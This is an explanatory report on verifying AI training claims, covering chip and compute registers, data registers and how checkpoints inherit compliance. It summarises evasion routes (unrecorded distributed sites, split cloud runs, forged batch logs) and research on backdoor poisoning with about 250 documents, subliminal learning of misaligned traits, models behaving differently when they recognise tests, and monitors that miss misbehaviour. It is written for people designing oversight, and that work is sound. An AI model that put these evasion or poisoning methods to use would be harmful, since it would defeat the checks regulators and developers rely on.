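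Ordinary training sent 2–3 gigabytes per second between the machines, while answering text questions sent about 10 kilobytes per second. Image generation came closest to the proposed limit of 1 megabyte per second, with peaks of 0.7. A DiLoCo run that synchronised every 500 steps cut total traffic from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but its bursts of 150–200 megabytes per second still made it detectable.

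The test used only four chips, and the limit may not work for every kind of training. For example, much of Run B might look like ordinary use of a model. Loading a model onto the chips also exceeds the limit, so the rules would need an exception for it. In this prototype, the developer's own software reported the traffic. Sarbakysh and Moskvin call such readings trivial to fake and say a real system would need protected hardware.

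A limit of this kind applies to chips that a verifier already knows about. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) simulates what a developer could do with unrecorded chips. Each simulated site has at most the computing power of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, the level above which one proposed treaty would require registration. The sites have ordinary internet connections of 100 megabits per second and up to two years to train.

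| Training compute reached (FLOP) | Sites needed | Cost of hardware | Compute for an equally good model in one data centre (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 10^25 | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| 10^26 | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 |

The first column excludes computation wasted by the slow connections, so the 34 sites would have to perform about 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP to reach 10^25. The last column is lower for the larger runs mainly because small sites can't hold a model big enough to make good use of so much training. Evasion looks affordable around the EU threshold, but at California's threshold of 10^26, a developer would spend $3.8 billion on a model that a single data centre could match with about a fifth of the compute.

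The bottom row is also the least certain. Rahman derived the efficiency figures from experiments with at most 16 copies of a model and 16 billion parameters, and some simulated runs use up to 250 times as many copies. Covenant-72B used only 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, but its results were better than some of the simulation's assumptions, so the estimates may understate what evaders could do.

Internet traffic would give investigators little help. Each site in the simulation could reach 10^25 FLOP while sending less than 40 megabits per second, below the average upload speed of an American connection. That traffic could still matter on rented chips, because cloud providers measure data entering and leaving. A job that sent 40 megabits per second continuously would pass the 40-terabyte limit in about three months. But no provider measures traffic at an undeclared site that the developer owns.

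Slowing connections to 10 megabits per second would make evasion far more expensive, raising the simulated cost of reaching 10^25 FLOP from $31 million to $2.8 billion. Sarbakysh and Moskvin's limit is slightly stricter, equivalent to 8 megabits per second, but a regulator could not realistically impose it on every home and office. Rahman rejects general caps on internet speed for this reason and recommends tracking the chips instead.

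### Joining the records

A chip register would show how many chips exist and who has them. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes registering each high-performance chip at the factory, then recording every owner, transfer and declared use. Under *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), owners of large clusters would declare them, and authorities would compare the declarations with the sales records of chip manufacturers and distributors. For each company, the check is:

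missing chips = chips acquired − chips sold or certified as destroyed − chips found in declared clusters

Suppose the example developer bought 11,000 chips, has 10,000 in its cluster and can prove that it scrapped 400. The other 600 are only 5.5% of its purchases, but over two years they could perform about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP. A developer might claim that missing chips broke, so the treaty proposal suggests that governments buy broken chips cheaply and certify their destruction.

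A register also needs a suitable definition of a large cluster. Proposals usually set the limit by computing speed, but some chips have a lot of memory for their speed, and memory determines how large a model each site can hold. Rahman recommends adding a memory limit, equal to the memory of 16 H100s. In the simulation, this raises the cost of secretly reaching 10^25 FLOP by about half and requires roughly five times as many sites for a model of the same quality. More sites need more staff, any of whom might report the operation, so Rahman also recommends rewards for whistleblowers. *The Closing Window* (2026) considers lowering the size limit further, but notes that this would make tracking harder and more intrusive.

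Chips sold before the register began are harder to trace. Future chips could confirm their approximate location by answering signals from known servers, since the delay in their reply limits how far away they can be, but many existing chips can't be upgraded to do this. According to Mondaq's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations* (2026), a committee of the US House of Representatives has approved a bill that would require location tracking for exported advanced chips.

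To add up the chip-hours a customer rents from different providers, the providers need to recognise that it is the same customer. Seferis and Fist suggest using coded identifiers instead of names. All providers would have to use the same code for a customer, and the codes for companies under common ownership would have to be traceable to the owner. Otherwise, a customer using two clouds could still appear in their records as two unrelated customers.

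Finally, a verifier needs to connect the records from different sites. When Run A is split, a checkpoint moves from the first cloud to the second. If both providers log its hash, the verifier can match the records and add the halves together. A developer could prevent the match by altering the file, but the second half of Run A would then start from a checkpoint with no valid record, which the rules for re-running samples would not allow. For parallel jobs, recorders on each data centre's outside connection, like those Cankaya and colleagues designed, could supply matching evidence.

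A new US rule already combines some of these records for a different purpose. Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a licence to supply advanced chips to a foreign data centre if they know that it gives companies based in China and certain other countries access to more than a set amount of computing power, equal to about 750 of the example cluster's chips. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) explains that the calculation includes capacity across "linked" data centres and can extend to a customer's own customers. But it is unclear whether operators must add together the capacity they provide to separate restricted companies, and split accounts raise the same question.

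Suppliers must also keep records of how the data centre checks its customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). American companies that use an exemption for shipments to five countries must report the product, quantity, parties and destination every month. Those reports could provide part of a chip register, although they do not cover safety procedures.

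### Confidentiality, jurisdiction and private clouds

Combined records would be sensitive even without code or data. They could reveal when a company started a large run and how much it was spending, and the cloud provider receiving them might be a competitor. Sharing them could also raise antitrust problems. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers report to the government only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. That protects honest customers, but a split run could go unreported because each half may look innocent to the provider that hosts it. A regulator that receives coded reports of all large jobs would find more split runs, but customers would have less confidentiality.

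Cloud providers also operate in many countries. European courts have twice struck down arrangements for transferring personal data to the United States, so an American demand for records on European customers would probably face a challenge. If only some countries required such records, developers could move their work elsewhere. Heim and colleagues propose an international body like the one that coordinates money-laundering rules, and access to advanced chips could depend on membership. Scher and Thiergart doubt that customer identification would work for verification between states. A government that wanted to hide a run could tell its providers to accept false names.

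Even the American rule has an uncertain legal basis. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the agency responsible had advised that its export regulations did not cover the service of providing computing capacity. The agency had also supported a bill to extend its powers.

The approach is weakest when a developer owns its cloud, as Google does. The company that trains the model would then verify its own identity, classify its own jobs and report on itself. To trust readings from its chips, a verifier would need tamper-resistant hardware, as Rahman and Tajdari recommend, or an external probe like the one in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026). Developers and cloud companies in close partnerships have a similar incentive to report falsely, because both profit from faster progress.

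Heim and colleagues suggest treating such developers somewhat like corporations that own banks, with direct inspections, whistleblower protections and rules that keep the cloud business sufficiently independent.

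## Accounting for shared training data

Cloud providers don't record what data their customers train on, so evidence for a claim about data must come from the developer's own storage. Many runs can read the same dataset, so a data register, like the attribution ledger, can correctly list one dataset in the histories of many models. Unlike a record of a cluster's chip-hours, the register has no fixed total that would reveal a missing entry.

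### What a data register records

A register lists each version of each dataset, how the developer made it and which runs read it. Suppose Run A's 14.4 trillion tokens came from 14.4 billion documents of about 1,000 tokens each. The example developer's register might contain these entries, with hashes shortened to four characters.

| Dataset | How the developer made it | Merkle root | Read by |
|---|---|---|---|
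| Web text, version 1 | Collected 16.0 billion public documents | 2e90 | Run C |
| Web text, version 2 | Screened version 1 and removed 1.6 billion documents | a7f1 | Run A |
| Task set | Bought from a contractor | 41c7 | Run B |
| Synthetic data | Generated with a named model and recorded instructions | d20b | Run B |

Removing a single document changes the Merkle root, so each version needs its own entry. If the developer later finds stolen medical records in version 2, it can make a version 3 without them, but the register will still show that Run A read version 2.

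The entry for version 2 should also list the documents the filter removed and include hashes of the filter's code and settings. A verifier can then draw random documents from version 1, run the same filter on them, and check that version 2 contains only the ones that pass. Comparing the lists of document hashes for the two versions would reveal anything the developer added after screening.

A batch log connects the data to the run by recording which documents the training software read at each step. The log can be very short if a random seed determines the order, because anyone with the seed and the dataset can reconstruct that order. The research group EleutherAI has published the exact data order for its Pythia language models.

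Akgül and colleagues would also commit the developer to each source's licence and to quotas on how much of each pass through the data may come from a given source. Their proofs can hide which examples the software selected, so a developer could show it had respected a quota without revealing its batches. They report no quota violations in their tests.

### Used, only used, and not used

The easiest claim to prove is that a run used certain data, such as examples that teach a model to refuse harmful requests. The verifier knows what to look for, and training on those examples leaves traces in the weights.

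Proving that a run used only the registered data is harder, because any extra data could be anything. The verifier has to show that the registered data fully explain the weights.

To prove that a run did not use certain data, such as a banned collection of virology papers, the developer must first show that the run used only the registered data, and then that the register doesn't contain the papers. A search for matching hashes would find exact copies, but it would miss a paper with one changed comma, a translation, or a model-generated summary.

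### Tests for added and removed data

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, developed a protocol for the first two claims. It relies on the fact that a model predicts text it has just trained on slightly better than similar text it has never seen. They measure this memorisation as:

memorisation of a document = average loss on unseen documents − loss on this document

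Loss measures prediction error, so a higher result means stronger memorisation. In the experiments, memorisation was usually highest at the first checkpoint after the model had trained on a document, then gradually faded. The protocol uses this pattern.

1. Before training, the developer hashes the whole dataset and uses the result to generate the starting weights and the data order. Some documents are set aside as the unseen ones.
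2. The developer saves checkpoints during the run and later gives them to the verifier with the data and code.
3. For each segment between two checkpoints, the verifier measures memorisation on 1% of the documents that the model supposedly read.
4. The verifier re-runs segments with weak memorisation or unusually large weight changes, plus some random ones.

The first step makes it hard to substitute another dataset later. Changing one character of one document produces a completely different order, which would no longer match the pattern of memorisation in the checkpoints.

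The memorisation tests cost about 1.3% as much as the original training. For Run A, that would be 160,000 chip-hours, before any re-runs.

Choi and colleagues tested the protocol on a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters, which they trained on 8.8 billion tokens in 18 segments. To simulate removed data, they skipped 5%, 50% or 95% of a segment. The memorisation test consistently distinguished even the 5% omission from honest training. It can also expose a developer that joins two runs together, because the later checkpoints show no memorisation of the data from before the join.

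Added data are harder to find, because the verifier can't test for memorisation of documents it doesn't know about. Choi and colleagues expanded one segment with either 50% more text of the same kind or 5% more from a different source, the code-sharing site GitHub. The memorisation test detected neither addition. But both changed the weights more than usual, and re-running the segment confirmed that the declared data didn't fully explain the change.

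The smaller addition was about 25 million tokens, or 0.3% of the run. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could escape detection by adding a modest amount of data to only a few segments, and that the protocol can't yet detect copyright violations or planted backdoors. A developer could also skip some declared data to make room for the extra. This would keep the weight changes normal, but the run might fail the memorisation test.

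Two other limits matter for the example cluster. Memorisation was weaker near the end of training, when a developer might add data to undo earlier safety training. It was stronger in larger models, which is encouraging for Run A. The protocol also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, because the attempts the model learns from don't exist before the run.

### Forging a data log

A batch log may be false even if it replays correctly. In most training, each step averages the weight adjustments calculated from the examples in a batch, and two different batches can have nearly the same average. Thudi and colleagues showed in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that a developer could exploit this to hide data it had used.

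Suppose someone asks a developer to delete their data from a model. To comply honestly, the developer would have to retrain the model without the data. A dishonest developer could keep the model and every checkpoint and forge only the training log. For each batch that contained the person's data, it would try many random batches of other examples and substitute the one that best reproduced the recorded step.

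The attack works better with larger batches because their averages vary less. In tests on a small network that recognises handwritten digits, batches of 1,000 examples reproduced the recorded weights to within about 10^−6. Thudi and colleagues also prove that, with large enough batches, two datasets with no examples in common can produce logs that match to within any tolerance above zero. They conclude that neither the weights nor the log can prove that a developer didn't use certain data. An auditor has to verify the process that produced them.

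*Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) later found the attack less effective in practice. It compared the errors that forgery causes with the differences between honest re-runs. For the same type of digit network, honest re-runs on the same hardware differed by only about 10^−8, so a forgery with an error of 10^−6 would stand out.

Replacing every example in a batch caused errors at least 10,000 times larger than honest variation in standard 32-bit arithmetic, and at least 100 times larger in the least precise format tested. Replacing one example was sometimes much easier, with errors ranging from about the size of honest variation to nearly 100,000 times larger, depending on the example and the stage of training. But a forger has to replace an example every time the run used it, including early in training, when its effect on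 the weights is usually larger and harder to imitate.

These results depend on the verifier re-running a forged step and choosing a suitable tolerance. Suliman and colleagues found that honest results could differ by 10^−6 between two types of chip, even with settings that gave identical results on the same chip. A verifier who allowed for that difference might accept the original forgery, while one who didn't might reject an honest developer. The experiments also used small networks of at most 5.7 million parameters.

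Theory gives some support to the verifier. Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, prove that, under certain conditions, the set of data points that could replace a given one shrinks rapidly as the tolerance ε gets smaller:

size of the set ≤ constant × ε^((d − r)/2)

Here d is the number of dimensions of the data, and r is a smaller number that depends on the model. If d − r were 100, halving the tolerance would shrink this limit by a factor of 2^50, or about 10^15. A forger would therefore be very unlikely to find a replacement by chance and might have to construct strange data that a statistical test could flag. But the theorem doesn't rule out forgery by someone who searches deliberately, and it doesn't provide a ready-made test.

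Some verification schemes now include defences against known attacks. For example, *zkUnlearner* (2025) combines zero-knowledge proofs of data deletion with defences against two of them, one that samples random batches and another that swaps an example for its closest neighbour.

The simplest defence is still to fix the data order before training. Choi and colleagues argue that this rules out the known forging attacks, but it doesn't stop a developer from adding unregistered data during the run. Baker and colleagues list detecting data designed to fool partial re-runs as an open research problem.

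### A dataset that is 98% screened

Suppose the register is accurate, but the developer screened only 98% of Run A's documents, leaving 288 million unscreened. Whether 98% compliance is acceptable depends on how much harm a small number of the unscreened documents could do.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, studied this with backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, the trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens.

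Souly and colleagues pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, giving larger models proportionally more data. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents and trained three models for each combination. Including extra runs that varied the amount of clean data, they trained 72 models.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the smallest model's standard training data and 0.00016% of the largest's. The number of poisoned documents therefore predicted success much better than their share of the training data.

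The same pattern held in fine-tuning. Researchers taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. The attack needed about the same number of poisoned examples when the clean data increased from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

Run A's unscreened 2% could hold more than a million sets of 250 documents. The developer could also double the dataset with screened text and report that 99% was screened instead of 98%, without removing any bad documents. Random spot checks wouldn't help much either. If Run A's data contained 250 poisoned documents, inspecting a million random documents would have only a 1.7% chance of finding at least one. For a 95% chance, the verifier would have to inspect about 170 million.

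These calculations extrapolate from 13-billion-parameter models to a much larger one, and producing gibberish is a fairly simple behaviour to plant. A second backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German, slowly weakened with further training on clean data. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether their backdoors would survive the later training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant.

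*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) followed backdoors through later training. In a 4-billion-parameter model, one type of poison triggered the planted behaviour 1.1% of the time after pretraining, 16.2% after fine-tuning on example answers and 12.5% after reinforcement learning. These averages have wide margins of error, and another type of poison had almost no effect on a smaller model. Still, a verifier who tested only the pretrained checkpoint could have dismissed a backdoor that later became much more effective.

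### Traits hidden in ordinary-looking data

Harmless-looking text can pass on a trait of the model that wrote it, so screening every document would not solve the whole problem. Cloud and colleagues demonstrated this effect, known as subliminal learning, in GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 models and a smaller open-weight model. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes how researchers instruct a teacher model to be obsessed with, for example, cats, and then have it continue lists of numbers. A student model fine-tuned on the numbers sometimes shows a preference for cats too, although its training data never mention them.

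Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) state in *Homeopathic Learning* that the teacher and student must start from the same weights. This limits the risk from text written by unrelated models. But developers often distil one model into another that shares its starting checkpoint, as Reflection did with Beam.

Researchers disagree about how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, which leaves the original weights frozen. Clarke and colleagues also observed a form of it when they fine-tuned all the weights of one model, but in most of those runs the trait disappeared later in training.

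The trait can also be harmful. Clarke and colleagues trained student models on number lists from a misaligned teacher, and the students then gave misaligned answers to some prompts. They also cite 2026 research by Gisler and colleagues, which found that content filtering alone is not a reliable defence against subliminal learning.

For synthetic data, the register should record which model wrote the text, what instructions that model received, and the screening result. It should do so even if a regulator exempts the data from a model's compute total.

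### When clean data strengthen poisoned data

Clarke and colleagues found cases where adding clean data strengthened the effect of bad data instead of diluting it.

In their main experiment, Clarke and colleagues instructed a teacher model to answer only in German and had it continue number lists for a user called Michael. A student model fine-tuned on 5,000 of these lists never answered ordinary questions in German. They then added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users without the German instruction. The student trained on this mix answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it mentioned other names. Training on only the 5,000 Michael lists for the same number of steps did not have this effect.

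Only the second dataset produced a backdoor, even though it was 95% clean by a simple count and the first was 0% clean. The effect also appeared in other settings.

| Behaviour when the trigger is present | Poisoned examples alone | Mixed with clean examples |
|---|---|---|
| Answers in German | 0% | 72.0% |
| Adopts a 19th-century persona, after training on outdated bird names | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Gives misaligned answers, after training on examples of cheating | 6.7% | 15.7% |
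| Misreads a digit as 7, after training on mislabelled images | 9.8% | 60.5% |

The third experiment is the closest to a real safety problem. Its trigger was an instruction that explicitly asked the model to satisfy a grading program. Developers can use such an instruction during training to stop cheating from spreading to other situations. With this instruction, the model gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time before training and 15.7% after training on data in which a fifth of the examples were poisoned. Under a normal instruction, the rate stayed near its original level, so an evaluation without the trigger would have missed the change.

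Clarke and colleagues suggest that the clean data provide a contrast. In the poisoned lists, the number task and the name Michael always appear together, so the student has no reason to connect German with the name in particular. The clean lists show the same task without the name or the trait. Their simple statistical model gives the share of the trait that the student picks up as:

L = 1 ÷ (1 + c/p + c/(a + q × n))

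Here, p is the number of poisoned examples, n is the number of clean ones, and q measures how similar the clean task is to the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, L is 3% with 5,000 poisoned examples alone and 76% when 100,000 closely matching clean ones are added. If the clean data are unrelated, q is 0 and L stays at 3%.

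The experiments broadly support the role of similarity. Replacing all the clean number lists with general instructions eliminated the German answers, as did removing the names. But the formula can't explain why one model learned German from 50,000 or more poisoned lists without any clean data. Clarke and colleagues treat the formula as a simplified hypothesis. They tested small models, mostly with LoRA, and did not test pretraining.

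Adding clean data doesn't always make poisoned data more effective. Clarke and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on subliminal learning in which the trait nearly disappeared when a quarter of the data came from an unbiased teacher. In Souly and colleagues' backdoor experiments, the amount of clean data hardly mattered. A verifier therefore can't estimate risk from the percentage of clean data without knowing what the rest contains and how the two interact.

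Approving each dataset separately doesn't establish that a mixture is safe. Clarke and colleagues warn that distillation from several specialists could accidentally create the contrast needed for a trigger. If one specialist had an unwanted trait, its subject area could become the trigger, and the other specialists' outputs would serve as clean data. The register should therefore record the exact mixture for each run, and evaluators should test the resulting model on every specialist's subject. Clarke and colleagues also suggest that, before mixing, developers remove tags or templates that identify a text's source, but they haven't tested this.

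### When to use percentages and when to use a boundary

A percentage is meaningful when each document contributes separately to the total. If the developer has licences for 98% of its documents, it may have to pay for or remove about 2% of them. Percentages also suit claims about volume, such as the share of text in each language or from each supplier. The verifier should still choose the unit, because 2% of the documents could contain 10% of the tokens if they were mostly books.

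Claims about poisoned, banned or otherwise dangerous data instead require an input boundary, which means a run can read only data that have passed a specified check. Controlled mass balance similarly sets a baseline that every input must meet. For Run A, the developer would have to screen the remaining 288 million documents or leave them out.

The platform has to enforce such a boundary while the job runs, by blocking access to unregistered files and logging the hash of everything the job loads. The verifier can't establish the boundary through tests after the run, because existing tests find large additions but may miss small ones.

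The developer doesn't need a separate store for each run. Run C can keep reading version 1 from the same disks as long as the platform denies Runs A and B access to it. Setting permissions for each run adds almost no overhead, unlike giving each run its own chips, which would waste capacity.

With reinforcement learning, the developer must account for more than the data it supplies. If the model in Run B can search the web, every page it reads may influence its training, including pages that someone has planted. The developer would have to either restrict the search to an approved collection or screen and log each page before the model sees it.

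A boundary is only as reliable as the check on the data that enters it. The developer could truthfully say that every document in Run A passed a particular filter, but not that none of them was poisoned. It should also report any exceptions by number and source. A verifier would learn far more from "We admitted 250 unscreened documents from one website" than from "we screened 99.999998% of our data", although both statements could describe the same dataset for Run A.

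## When a checkpoint inherits or loses its compliance status

An input boundary covers only one run. The next run can start from the finished checkpoint and use any inputs its developer chooses, so a verifier needs rules for which claims about a model also apply to models trained from it.

A claim that all the training data passed a filter is about a model's history. It holds for a descendant only if it holds for every parent and for everything the developer has added since:

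claim holds for child = holds for parent 1 AND parent 2 (if any) AND the new training

After one unscreened training step, no later model on that branch can truthfully be described as trained only on screened data, however much screened training follows. A passed evaluation describes the behaviour of the weights that were tested, so it no longer applies after any further training, however careful, but the developer can replace it by testing the new weights.

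### Links in the family graph

| Link to the parent | Claim about history | Claim about behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Continued training or fine-tuning | Holds if the new data and run also complied | Lapses |
| Merging | Holds if it holds for every merged model | Lapses, even if every parent passed |
| Distillation | Holds if it also holds for the teacher | The teacher's results don't transfer |
| Selecting one of several branches | Unchanged for the selected branch | Still applies, but is weaker if the test guided the selection |

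The compute a training job uses is a poor guide to how much it changes a model. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*, put fine-tuning at around 1% of pretraining compute, and at about 14% in the largest case they knew of for a language model. They also cite estimates that improvements after pretraining can raise a model's abilities as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. Reinforcement learning has since grown far beyond those percentages and can make some traits more common, including misaligned ones. Researchers are still working out why, and Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to measure the training pressures responsible. For now, an evaluation of Run A's checkpoint gives little assurance about Run B's.

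Merging can change a model with almost no computation. Averaging the weights of the 200-billion-parameter models from Run B and Run C takes about 6 × 10^11 operations, which one chip at peak speed could do in less than a thousandth of a second. The merged model would inherit Run C's unmonitored training, and neither original model's test results would apply to it.

A distilled model's record has to list the teacher model as a parent, even where the rule for counting compute leaves out the teacher's, because subliminal learning can pass on traits that data filters don't detect.

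Selecting the best of several branches can make a test result misleading, even though it changes no weights. Suppose the developer trains 20 branches from Run A's checkpoint, all of them unsafe, and a test wrongly passes an unsafe branch 5% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one branch passes is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. The developer could then release a branch that passed and accurately report its result. To interpret that result, a verifier needs to know how many branches the developer tried. The verifier could also hold back a second test that isn't used to select the branch.

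Monitoring during training raises the same problem. According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, the company tracks signs of misalignment throughout reinforcement learning and uses them when deciding whether to continue or modify a run. That is sensible, but the branch with the fewest warnings may be the best behaved or the one whose misbehaviour the monitor misses.

Repeating the parent's tests on the child may also reveal less than they did about the parent. OpenAI notes that a test environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. Still, in one of the company's studies, models with better test results also tended to behave better in real use.

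### Run B's model and Run C's model

If Run C again starts from Run A's checkpoint and reads the unscreened web text, the models have the following status.

| Claim | Run A's checkpoint | Run B's model | Run C's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| All training data passed the required screening | Yes | Only if the task set and synthetic data also passed | No |
| The developer followed the procedure in all training runs | Yes | Yes | No, only for the 82% of chip-hours from Run A |
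| Total training compute | 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP | 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, or 2.6 × 10^25 with synthetic data | 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Passed an evaluation | Needs its own | Needs its own | Needs its own |

Run C used only 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP, but its model is above the EU threshold because Run A's compute also counts. Training the model further with monitoring would not repair its record. The developer could return to Run A's checkpoint, whose status is unaffected by later training, and repeat the work under the procedure, which would take another 2.6 million chip-hours. Or it could evaluate Run C's model and claim only that the model passed the evaluation.

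The two branches can also rejoin. If Run C's model later generates training data for a successor to Run B's model, the successor inherits Run C's history.

Someone may discover years later that the filter for Run A had a bug. The screening claim then fails for Run A's checkpoint and for every descendant, including models at other companies, but a certificate attached to each file would still show the old status. It would be safer for a register to work out a model's status from the family graph whenever someone asks. The register could also list everyone who needs to be told about the bug.

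### Triggers for a fresh check

A developer may save thousands of checkpoints in one run and can't fully evaluate all of them, so it needs a rule for when a model has changed enough to require a new check.

In the EU, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider, with duties of its own, only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The law firm Freshfields explains that this threshold is a proxy for a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. If the company can't find out or estimate the original compute, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP for models with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for other general-purpose models.

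Suppose two outside companies carried out Runs B and C on a published copy of Run A's checkpoint. The first company would become a provider because Run B used 42% of Run A's compute. The second would not, since Run C used 22%, as long as it knew Run A's total. If it didn't, the limit would fall from 5.8 × 10^24 to 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, and Run C would exceed it, so the second company would become a provider too.

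A company that passes the limit usually has to document only its own changes. But if the original model posed systemic risk, the company takes on all the duties for such models, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

In the example cluster, however, one developer did all three runs, so they count as work on a single model and the one-third rule doesn't apply (Orrick, *EU Commission*, 2025). The rule therefore determines who is responsible for a modified model, but is much less useful for deciding when the original developer's evaluations have expired.

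A behavioural trigger would compare what the model does before and after the change. Erben and colleagues observe that frequent updates make it hard to distinguish new models from modified ones. Their study is part of a Joint Research Centre collection that includes a separate framework for making this distinction from behavioural changes. This approach suits merging and low-compute fine-tuning, which a compute limit would miss. Its weakness is that deciding whether a model needs testing already requires some testing. A short set of tests could determine whether a longer set is needed, but it would miss a backdoor if nobody tried its trigger phrase.

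AI companies' own policies have used compute, time and capability to decide when to evaluate a model again. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from 2023, called for evaluations whenever effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms) more than doubled. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from 2024, aimed for an evaluation at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Both companies have since revised their frameworks.

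Anthropic once had a three-month interval between evaluations too. According to its version history (2026), the company completed one set of evaluations three days late and then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. The company also admits there that its methods could not support confident predictions about a sixfold safety margin in the earlier policy.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from July, requires a report on the risks of its models every three to six months instead of with each release. Between reports, the company must publish an analysis if it publicly deploys a model "significantly more capable" than any whose risks it has already analysed. If it finds that a model used only inside the company could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. Anthropic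 decides what counts as significant and may analyse similar models as a group. Run B's model would probably need its own analysis, while a slightly retrained version could wait for the next report.

### Limits based on perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed that developers across the industry agree on limits they would not cross until they can monitor AI behaviour well enough. The limits would be based on perplexity, which measures a model's errors in predicting text, and on other measurements. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, also recommends that developers compare their models' perplexity or its logarithm, the pretraining loss.

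GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91 on test data drawn from OpenAI's own code. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports that a later model, with a loss of about 0.76, began to solve open mathematical problems, and that OpenAI expects further major advances between 0.68 and 0.70. On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, developed the idea of using perplexity as a safety metric. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that their limits could change as safeguards improve, and that the first would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model.

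The main difficulty is that pretraining loss describes only the top of the family graph. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, said in a reply for the company on 4 December, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. Runs B and C could therefore produce very different models that both inherit Run A's loss. Kaplan compared OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of general ability. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figures.

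| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Zvi Mowshowitz makes a similar point in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* about OpenAI's graph, which shows little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Nearly all the progress between them came from later training, which a loss limit would not have covered.

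Kaplan also warns that a limit on pretraining alone could push developers towards smaller base models and more reinforcement learning, which may be less safe. IT之家, a Chinese technology site, reports that Kaplan thinks developers could manipulate the measure as well. Companies are already difficult to compare because each measures loss on its own data.

The two sides are closer than this exchange suggests. Pachocki acknowledges that reasoning can make a model more capable without lowering its perplexity, and OpenAI wants other evaluations used alongside perplexity. Kaplan supports sharing loss figures but would combine a capability score taken after all training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. For a family of models, the capability score is the most important addition because it can differ between branches.

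A compute threshold can also miss frontier models. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP to train, according to the same reply.

Anthropic has also adopted a rule about using a model to help build its successor. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model for research meant to make future models more capable. Safety and security work is exempt. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that outsiders can't check the dates and that Anthropic itself decides which work is exempt. An append-only log could answer the first objection by showing when the checkpoint existed and which logged jobs used it, but it wouldn't show whether a job described as safety research was actually safety research.

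### How small changes add up

Splitting work into small stages can also defeat these triggers if they compare each model only with its parent. Suppose four companies in turn train a descendant of Run A's checkpoint, each using 30% as much compute as went into the model it received.

| Company | Total chip-hours so far (millions) | Added compute, compared with the model received | Added compute, compared with Run A |
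|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.6 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 20.3 | 30% | 69% |
| 3 | 26.4 | 30% | 120% |
| 4 | 34.3 | 30% | 186% |

If each company compared its work only with the model it received, none would exceed the one-third limit, even though the final model has had nearly three times as much training as Run A's checkpoint. If they all measured from that checkpoint, which was the last to undergo a full check, the second company's work would trigger another full check.

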